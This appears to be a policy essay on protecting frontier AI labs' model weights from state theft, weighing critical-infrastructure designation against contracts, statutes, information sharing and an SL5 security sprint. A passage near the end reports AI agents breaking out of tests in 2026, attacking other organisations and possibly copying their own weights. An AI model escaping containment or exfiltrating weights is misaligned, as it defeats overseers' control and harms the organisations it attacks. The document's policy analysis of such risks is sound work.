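Nuclear plants had binding rules decades before the government kept a list of critical infrastructure. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires operators to have a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can attach security conditions to it. Listing the industry later added a forum for coordination but no new power to regulate. The commission can still regulate the industry, although President Trump ordered it in May 2025 to revise its reactor security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens.

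Blackouts led to the power grid's rules. In 1965, a failure in Ontario cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. In response, the industry created a body to promote voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, so the body itself asked Congress for stronger legal powers, according to Mitch and colleagues. Congress granted them in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Regulators approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards in 2008. The industry still drafts the standards, and the government approves and enforces them. A 2019 GAO review found that the standards did not fully cover the practices a leading standards organisation recommended.

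The electricity case partly supports the idea of a first step, because an organisation that began with voluntary standards later had the expertise and a reason to ask for compulsory ones. But that organisation had already existed for about thirty years when the 1998 list appeared. An industry body for AI security, such as the SL5 task force, could develop in the same way whether or not the president designates AI.

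Pipelines had been designated critical infrastructure for 23 years before they got binding cybersecurity rules. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) relied on voluntary guidelines until May 2021, when a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the main fuel line to the East Coast for several days. Less than three weeks later, TSA ordered the most important operators to report incidents to CISA, name a cybersecurity coordinator and look for gaps in their defences. A second directive in July required specific protections. In 2022, after operators complained that this directive was too rigid, TSA let them choose how to achieve the required results. It kept renewing its directives and in November 2024 proposed a permanent rule to replace them.

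The attack gave TSA a political reason to act, but it could act this quickly because a transport security law from November 2001 already let it issue emergency orders without the usual public comment period. After the 2003 blackout, by contrast, the government needed two years to get a new law and longer to write the standards. If a foreign state stole an AI lab's model weights tomorrow, the government would be in a position more like the one after the blackout, because no agency appears to have a similar standing power to order labs to protect their weights.

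The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the lead federal agency for the water sector, tried to create a cybersecurity mandate by reinterpreting an old law. In March 2023 it told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority and skipped the proper procedure. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

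The following month, hackers linked to Iran took over a control device at a small water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The letter from Senator Padilla's office cites an August 2026 report of further Iranian cyberattacks on American water systems. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to EPA that they have done so, but this leaves the government relying on each utility's own account. The water sector's twenty-five years on the critical infrastructure list did not help EPA defend a modest inspection rule in court. An agency that stretched an existing law to cover AI labs could lose in the same way.

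The chemical programme is the closest of these cases to the problem of stolen model weights, and it shows that a mandate can deal with theft directly. It aimed to prevent theft and misuse as well as sabotage, since a thief could make a weapon from stolen chemicals and use it elsewhere. Congress first authorised the programme in 2006 and gave it a firmer legal basis in 2014. CISA required high-risk plants to meet 18 performance standards, including ones for deterring theft, controlling access and securing computer systems, but let each plant decide how.

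A mandate can also end while the label remains, as happened when the programme lapsed in July 2023 because Congress had never made its authority permanent. In 2020 the GAO had already found that the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants no longer found it relevant.

A permanent mandate can also weaken if nobody pays for enforcement. Health care is a designated sector with binding federal rules for protecting patients' records, but the number of investigators enforcing those rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, according to Mitch and colleagues. Complaints and reported incidents rose substantially over the same period.

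### Britain's designation of data centres

The British government tried a version of the AI proposal on 12 September 2024, when it designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the British equivalent of the American label. Data centres were the first addition to the British list since space and defence in 2015. The government promised a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and help coordinating the emergency services after an incident. An American lead agency offers much the same services.

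Legislation followed designation in Britain, which appears to support the first-step claim. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covered most data centres of at least one megawatt. The threshold was ten megawatts for data centres that a company runs only for its own use. Operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents, with a maximum penalty of £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

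However, the order of events makes the label's contribution doubtful. The Conservative government had consulted on compulsory security standards for data centres in December 2023, nine months before the designation. The new Labour government announced its cybersecurity bill in July 2024, also before the designation, but did not then commit to including data centres. The label may have made their inclusion easier to justify, or it could equally have been a product of a policy already moving toward regulation.

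The British case also partly supports critics who see designation as a favour to industry. The government presented the new status partly as reassurance for investors, and in the same announcement it welcomed a developer's plan to spend £3.75 billion on a data centre in Hertfordshire. A developer in a planning dispute has an obvious reason to say its building would be critical national infrastructure.

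But a developer who cited the designation and won permission might have won it anyway. In July 2024, two months before the designation, ministers had already taken over developers' appeals after councils in Buckinghamshire and Hertfordshire refused their data centres. In December 2024 the government told councils, through revised national planning policy, to plan for data centres. That policy gives developers a more direct argument than a security designation does. The British experience therefore shows that a government can promote an industry and designate it at the same time, but it is weak evidence that the designation itself wins planning permission.

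### Whether the label was necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The label was not necessary for binding rules in any of the American cases. Nuclear regulation long predated the label, and the laws behind the grid, pipeline and chemical rules gave regulators their powers directly, without requiring the industry to be on a presidential list. The water and election cases show that the label was not enough to produce binding rules either. In Britain, the label came shortly before a bill, but the government had considered compulsory standards before applying it.

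The label helped most with elections, where it probably led to the creation of the councils and a larger information-sharing centre. It mattered much less for the grants and the first federal services, which the 2016 attack is enough to explain. It may have helped slightly with pipelines, because TSA already knew the operators when it had to write rules quickly. For nuclear plants, it is hard to find any effect on security that the licensing system would not have produced.

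In the election case, the officials who stood to gain free services spent months trying to have the label removed, which also counts against the idea that designation is mainly a favour recipients seek. But they were protecting the states' authority. A company has no constitutional powers to defend, so a lab might welcome designation.

A label may work slowly, as supporters could fairly argue. A sector council might make officials more familiar with a problem, so that Congress acts sooner after a disaster, and nobody could trace the law back to the designation. The timing only weakly supports this. The grid got a binding law about seven years after it joined the list, and pipelines got binding cybersecurity rules after 23 years. Both changes came soon after a failure that millions of people noticed. An undetected theft of model weights would create no such pressure, which is a reason to expect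 binding rules for AI labs to take longer than those for pipelines did, unless another kind of incident prompts Congress to act.

These seven cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Governments designate industries they already worry about and might have regulated anyway, so even a close match between labels and mandates could exaggerate the label's effect. Most of the cases also involve local monopolies or public bodies that provide a physical service, whereas frontier labs are private companies in a fast-moving market. The evidence on results is even weaker. Mitch and colleagues compared security rules across several industries but could not say which approach produced the best security, because companies and regulators publish so little about how well their defences perform.

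## Protecting AI labs without a new sector, or with conditions attached

A government could accept that foreign states threaten AI labs and still see no need for a new sector. Protection comes from vetted staff, isolated networks, early warnings and inspections, and the government can pursue each of these without creating one. CISA's leadership holds a version of this position.

### CISA's move from sectors to assets

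Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told an airport security conference in 2026 that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," according to GovCIO. He gave communications and data centres as examples and described AI itself as derived from what critical infrastructure provides. CISA would rather identify the particular systems whose compromise would do the most harm, such as power grid connections and health care databases, than call a whole industry critical. In May he said the agency was ranking individual owners and operators and wanted to write "joint action plans" with them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*.

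*From Code to Concrete*, an HSToday article by a former Homeland Security official, makes the related argument that running AI models draws on at least five existing sectors: information technology, critical manufacturing, energy, telecommunications and water. It says officials should therefore identify the firms in those sectors that AI depends on, including some that few people think of as infrastructure, such as Nvidia and the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric. Unlike Andersen, the former official counts model developers as part of AI's critical infrastructure.

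Andersen's reasoning has a gap, because the statute defines criticality by the effect of losing a system, not by what the system depends on. Electricity counts as critical even though many power stations depend on gas pipelines. His view makes more sense as a claim about priorities. If an AI service fails because its data centre has lost power, the right remedy is to guard the data centre and its power supply. But that does not protect against poisoned training data or a thief who uses an engineer's password to copy model weights remotely.

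Ranking individual assets could still suit labs better than creating a sector for them. There are only a few frontier labs, and CISA could treat the systems that hold their weights as separate assets. But Andersen's examples are mostly services that the public would miss, and in May he stressed ease of recovery, which doesn't help when weights are stolen.

Andersen does not appear to have changed his mind. On 3 June, he listed the security of advanced models among three areas of AI security in which CISA would "have a foot", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*. That gives the agency work to do with labs without calling them critical. A government release from early December, quoted by The Blaze, still lists AI developers separately from infrastructure providers. Andersen's opinion may soon count for less. Starks (2026) reported in November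 that the time limit on his acting appointment was running out and no nominee was in sight, although some lawmakers and officials wanted him to stay (*Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*).

### Placing labs in the information technology sector

The least disruptive change would be for CISA to state explicitly that frontier labs belong to the information technology sector, which it already leads. CISA could then add the labs' risks to the sector's plan, give them a named contact and offer them council seats. These steps don't require an act of Congress, but they also don't provide new funding.

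Makers of operational technology, the computers that control machinery, offer a loose precedent. Andersen said in February that they once had to "nest" under the information technology council, according to CyberScoop. He hoped to improve this arrangement because some groups had not had a real chance to take part. A few AI labs could similarly struggle for attention among software companies with other concerns. An industry council under ANCHOR-CI would give them more opportunity to take part, though Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* criticizes the new system for omitting the liability protection its predecessor offered.

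Clear membership in an existing sector would probably make the coming incident-reporting rules binding on labs. Brown, Brown and White (2026), in *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, advise companies that operating within one of the 16 sectors is likely to bring them under those rules. Putting labs in an existing sector would therefore avoid the legal doubt that a 17th would create.

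### An information-sharing centre for AI

In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration promised an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director's office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. In February 2026, Andersen told reporters that the centre was still a "pre-decisional memo" with no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government does not seem to have launched it since. A private body at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida has used the same name since October 2025, according to its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

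Such a centre could help directly against theft. Suppose spies posing as recruiters send an infected file to engineers at one lab. The lab spots it and sends the file's fingerprint and the sender's address to the centre, which removes the lab's name and alerts the other labs. They search their email and may find that the same spies got in a month earlier. The incident-reporting law would not produce this warning, because the failed attempt was not a substantial incident and the other labs did not know they had been breached.

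An information-sharing centre depends on what its members choose to tell it, and labs may withhold information because they compete for the same customers and staff. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their networks and share what they find, but it expires in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In February, FDD (2026) called for a long-term renewal after Congress had extended the law for only a few months at a time. The president can set up a centre without Congress, but Congress would have to renew the law to keep that protection in force.

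### The June 2026 order and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June created two arrangements that involve the labs without designating them as critical infrastructure. Both deal mainly with the harm the newest models could do outside the labs.

The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified test of how well a model can hack, as part of the voluntary framework for new models. As Cooley explains, the NSA's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The government's 30-day early access applies to these models. The order requires safeguards for the developer's secrets during this access, including protection against insiders, but they apply to the government's handling of the model and do not set a standard for the lab. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory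 licensing.

The administration has kept the framework private. It presented the arrangement to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at a White House meeting in early August, and smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A start-up cannot easily prepare for rules that its largest rivals have seen but it has not. So the fear that government help will favour leading labs applies to informal arrangements too, perhaps more strongly, because a designation would at least be public.

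The other arrangement, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, began on 14 July. Advanced models can find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and several companies may waste time on the same flaw. Gold Eagle collects the reports, confirms that each flaw is real, removes duplicates and decides which flaws to fix first. It then alerts software makers to the flaws through a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The Treasury, the Pentagon and CISA run it, and companies join voluntarily. Developers of open-source models take part, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, but the White House has not named the members.

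Gold Eagle treats the labs as suppliers of tools for defending banks, hospitals and utilities. According to S&P Global (2026), it uses models such as Anthropic's Mythos to get warnings and fixes to defenders. Labs run much of the same software as everyone else, so faster fixes also close some of the ways into their own networks. Those fixes don't protect a lab against a bribed employee or a flaw in software that only it uses.

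The White House can also influence labs without a written framework. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that, before the framework existed, the White House restricted one Anthropic release through export controls, which it later lifted, and asked OpenAI to limit one of its releases. In principle, it could press labs on security in the same way. But such pressure is unpredictable, and AI companies have responded by asking for more consistent rules.

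### The September accord and the plans to enforce it

The accord that leading AI companies signed with the president on 29 September is voluntary, although he called it "morally binding". Their promise to hire outside auditors could matter for security, depending on what the auditors check. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own policy will not find that the policy is too weak to stop a spy.

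Officials are considering firmer measures. On 4 October the president set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, said that mandatory incident reporting was under consideration (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). His deputy, Scott Kupor, suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Kupor also pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Those laws work best after a product has injured someone, and it is unclear whether they would let officials punish a lab for protecting its weights poorly before anything had gone wrong.

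The force has already called incident reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report. The statement included no penalty, and by mid-November the force was still working on reporting standards.

Most of this effort is a response to AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026 and attacked other organisations. NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents on 16 October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies distinguish these incidents, in which the AI is the source, from ordinary cyber incidents, in which the computer system is the target. The agencies recommend strict limits on what an agent can connect to, and they warn that an agent might copy model weights. A network that stops a model from sending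 out its weights should also slow down a human thief. But the practices do not cover foreign recruiters or tampering with hardware.

### RAND's comparison of compliance regimes

Mitch and colleagues looked at what makes companies follow security rules at all. They studied seven American regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care, interviewed people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and reviewed the published literature. They concluded that a regime needs four things:

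- leadership with enough authority, money and expertise
- clear security requirements
- a way to verify compliance, such as audits
- a way to enforce it, such as penalties or the loss of a benefit.

Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security. They also recommended that duties match a company's risk and capacity, and that companies have a say in designing them. Designation alone would supply part of the first item and none of the other three.

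The RAND team then outlined four approaches for AI and judged each by how much security it would achieve, how likely companies were to comply, and how well it limited the burden on them.

A law enforced by a new institute in the Commerce Department rated high on security and compliance and worst on burden. Inspectors could visit labs, government hackers could test their defences, and the institute could suspend a lab's operations. An approval scheme for labs that sell to federal agencies rated medium on all three. An industry body that certified its own members rated medium-low on security and compliance but did well on burden, because developers would shape the rules. Voluntary cooperation rated low on security and compliance and cost companies only what they chose to spend. The June framework, Gold Eagle and the accord in its present form are closest to voluntary cooperation.

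The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements. RAND does not pick one option as the best. It says strict government-led rules may be warranted if officials believe frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and lighter arrangements may be enough if they do not. The narrower question here is whether a lab can keep out a capable state, and only the law that the RAND team describes explicitly aims to protect against state attackers.

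### Security terms in government contracts

Contracts are the strongest route the executive branch could take alone. In RAND's version, the White House budget office would set the policy and the General Services Administration would extend FedRAMP, its approval scheme for cloud services, to AI developers. Outside assessors would check each lab, and a lab that failed could lose its approval.

A lab can avoid the security terms in a federal contract by turning the contract down. In an invented example, a contract brings a lab $200 million a year, of which $40 million is profit, and the security terms would cost $50 million a year more than the lab planned to spend. The lab is $10 million a year better off without the contract. If every agency adopted the same terms and the lab could win three such contracts, its profit would be $120 million and the terms would be worth accepting. Common terms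 are therefore stronger than terms each agency writes for itself, but a lab would still refuse them if they cost more than federal business is worth to it.

A government that uses contracts to protect labs also gives up some of that protection whenever it drops a supplier over a dispute about something else. While the Pentagon excludes Anthropic from defence work, for example, security terms in defence contracts cannot bind the company, yet its models are as attractive to a foreign state as before. Security terms in the big cloud companies' contracts would cover more labs, including some that sell nothing to the government.

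### A statute that sets the standard directly

Congress could order frontier labs to protect their model weights without designating the labs as critical infrastructure. Most of the recent proposals instead deal with how developers test and release their models. The bill that most directly addresses theft is the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly. It would direct the NSA to study the weaknesses of advanced AI, visit facilities and recommend ways to protect weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*. The NSA would report after 180 days and again a year later, with a public version each time. Labs could ignore its recommendations, but a later mandate could build on them. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

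In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of OpenAI's framework, Khan (2026) warns that Congress could override state laws years before federal evaluators have working tests for the risks those laws cover. Several of those tests depend on science that does not exist yet, such as a way to measure whether a model could escape control.

Standards for securing model weights are further along than standards for how models behave. RAND published its security levels in 2024, the SL5 task force has a draft standard, and a lab can reach SL3 with methods that other industries already use. Congress could therefore require labs to secure their weights before it settles the harder questions about model behavior, and without affecting state law.

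Khan also suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. They would suit security inspections too, since the best testers of a lab's defences already work for the NSA. She also notes that binding rules are harder for an agency to revise than guidance, because it must publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. For security, this slows the agency down when attackers change their methods, but makes it harder for labs to rewrite the rules in private.

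### A sprint to SL5

A law can't usefully require a level of security that nobody knows how to build. RAND thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024, and a lab ordered to meet it next year could comply only by shutting down. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a national sprint to develop the missing security. IFP treats protecting labs as an engineering project with a target, whereas designation assigns responsibility for protecting them.

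The project would have to implement the isolation in the SL5 task force's draft standard without slowing researchers too much or preventing customers from using the model. It would also need chips from a supply chain that no foreign intelligence service has tampered with. No lab has much reason to pay for all this alone, because its rivals would benefit from the designs.

On the five-year estimate from Gekker and colleagues, even a sprint that began in 2027 would not deliver SL5 before 2032. More money might shorten that, but it cannot do much to speed up building secure facilities and replacing hardware. Intermediate results, such as designs for SL4, would be useful sooner.

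A sprint also helps only if labs adopt the designs it produces. If SL5 slows research by, say, a tenth, a lab that adopts it alone falls behind the others, so each lab has a reason to wait even if the designs are free. A statutory deadline would remove that reason by applying to every lab at once. Agencies could start some of the design work with existing research money, but a programme of the size SL5 implies would need an appropriation.

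### A designation with conditions

Someone who still wants a new sector could meet the objections with a six-part design. The most important parts would require Congress to act.

| Part | Objection it answers | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits that depend on audited security | The labs gain favours without duties | The president, for benefits that agencies control |
| Binding duties above a threshold | The label is empty, or duties would crush entrants | Congress |
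| Dedicated funds | The lead agency cannot do the job | Congress |
| No pre-emption of state law | The labs would escape state rules | The president can disclaim it; only Congress can put it in law |
| Restricted lists of assets | The government would draw attackers a map | CISA, under existing secrecy rules |
| An expiry date | Favours would outlast their purpose | The president for the label; Congress for the duties |

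The Solarium Commission's proposal for systemically important infrastructure also offered benefits in exchange for duties. It is hard to decide which benefits to withhold from a lab that fails to meet its duties. If CISA learns that a foreign service has targeted a lab, refusing to warn it because it failed an audit would harm the public as well as the lab. Every lab should therefore receive urgent warnings and help during an attack. The government can safely withhold benefits that a lab wants for commercial reasons, such as faster permits, a role in drafting standards and the right to advertise its status.

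The audit's standard would need to rise over time. Based on estimates from Gekker and colleagues, the government could require SL3 after one year and SL4 after three, and leave SL5 until a sprint had produced workable designs. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary by a security executive, warns against a "compliance ceiling", where companies do only what the checklist requires. Test attacks by the government would reduce that risk, because they can expose weaknesses the checklist misses.

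Funding is the part most likely to be missing. The president can move small sums, and the June order already told officials to look for grant programmes with money to spare for AI tools that find software flaws. Steady funding requires an appropriation or a fee. Nuclear plants pay fees to their regulator, and Congress could charge labs above the threshold in the same way. If five labs each paid a hypothetical $20 million a year, the lead agency would have $100 million for their security, and a cut to CISA's general budget would be less likely to end the work. But officials might become reluctant to upset the companies that paid their salaries.

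An expiry date that covered everything could do harm, as the lapse of the chemical plant inspections did in 2023. The information-sharing law now risks lapsing every few months. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes a softer model, in which the Secretary of Homeland Security can extend ANCHOR-CI after its first two years. A better design for labs would let the benefits expire after perhaps five years unless the government published evidence that security had improved, but keep the duties in force until Congress repealed them. Labs would then have a reason to support the review instead of waiting for the rules to expire.

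A political weakness of the whole package is that a president could announce the designation in an afternoon, while the duties and funds might take years or never arrive. Until they did, the designation would be the empty label that critics expect. The president could guard against this by making the designation take effect only after Congress passed a security duty and a budget. But a Congress willing to pass both could do so without the designation, which would then add only a formal lead agency and a place in the sector system.

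### How the routes compare

The table compares the routes as of December 2026. Entries for measures that nobody has adopted are based on a competent version of each.

| Route | Addresses weight theft? | Funded? | Enforceable? | Burden on entrants | Possible without Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology sector | Only if CISA makes it a priority | From CISA's existing budget | No, apart from incident reporting | Low | Yes |
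| AI information-sharing centre | In part, through warnings | No known budget | No | Low if membership is free | Yes, but legal protection for sharing needs renewal |
| Contract terms | Yes, for labs that accept them | Labs pay, and may recover it in prices | Yes, through loss of the contract | Medium | Yes |
| June 2026 framework | Hardly | From existing budgets | No | Low, though the rules are private | Already in place |
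| Gold Eagle | Indirectly, through software fixes | From existing budgets | No | Low | Already in place |
| September 2026 accord | Only if auditors check for it | Companies pay | No | None for companies that have not signed | Already in place |
| Statute on lab security | Yes | Only if Congress adds money or fees | Yes | High without a threshold or subsidy | No |
| SL5 sprint | Yes, but slowly | Needs an appropriation | No | Could lower it by sharing designs | Only a small start |
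| Conditional designation | Yes, if the audits cover it | Only if Congress provides the funds | In part; fully only with a statute | Low below the threshold | In part |

Of the options, the three measures already in place offer the least protection against theft, mainly because the administration designed them for other problems. A statute would offer the most, but it might be years away. In the meantime, the executive branch could add common security terms to federal contracts, including those with the cloud companies that host the labs. These terms could require SL3 from the start, since a lab can reach that level in about a year. The executive branch could also have CISA state that labs belong to the information technology sector. If Congress later passed a mandate, outside assessors would already have examined the labs by the time its inspections began.
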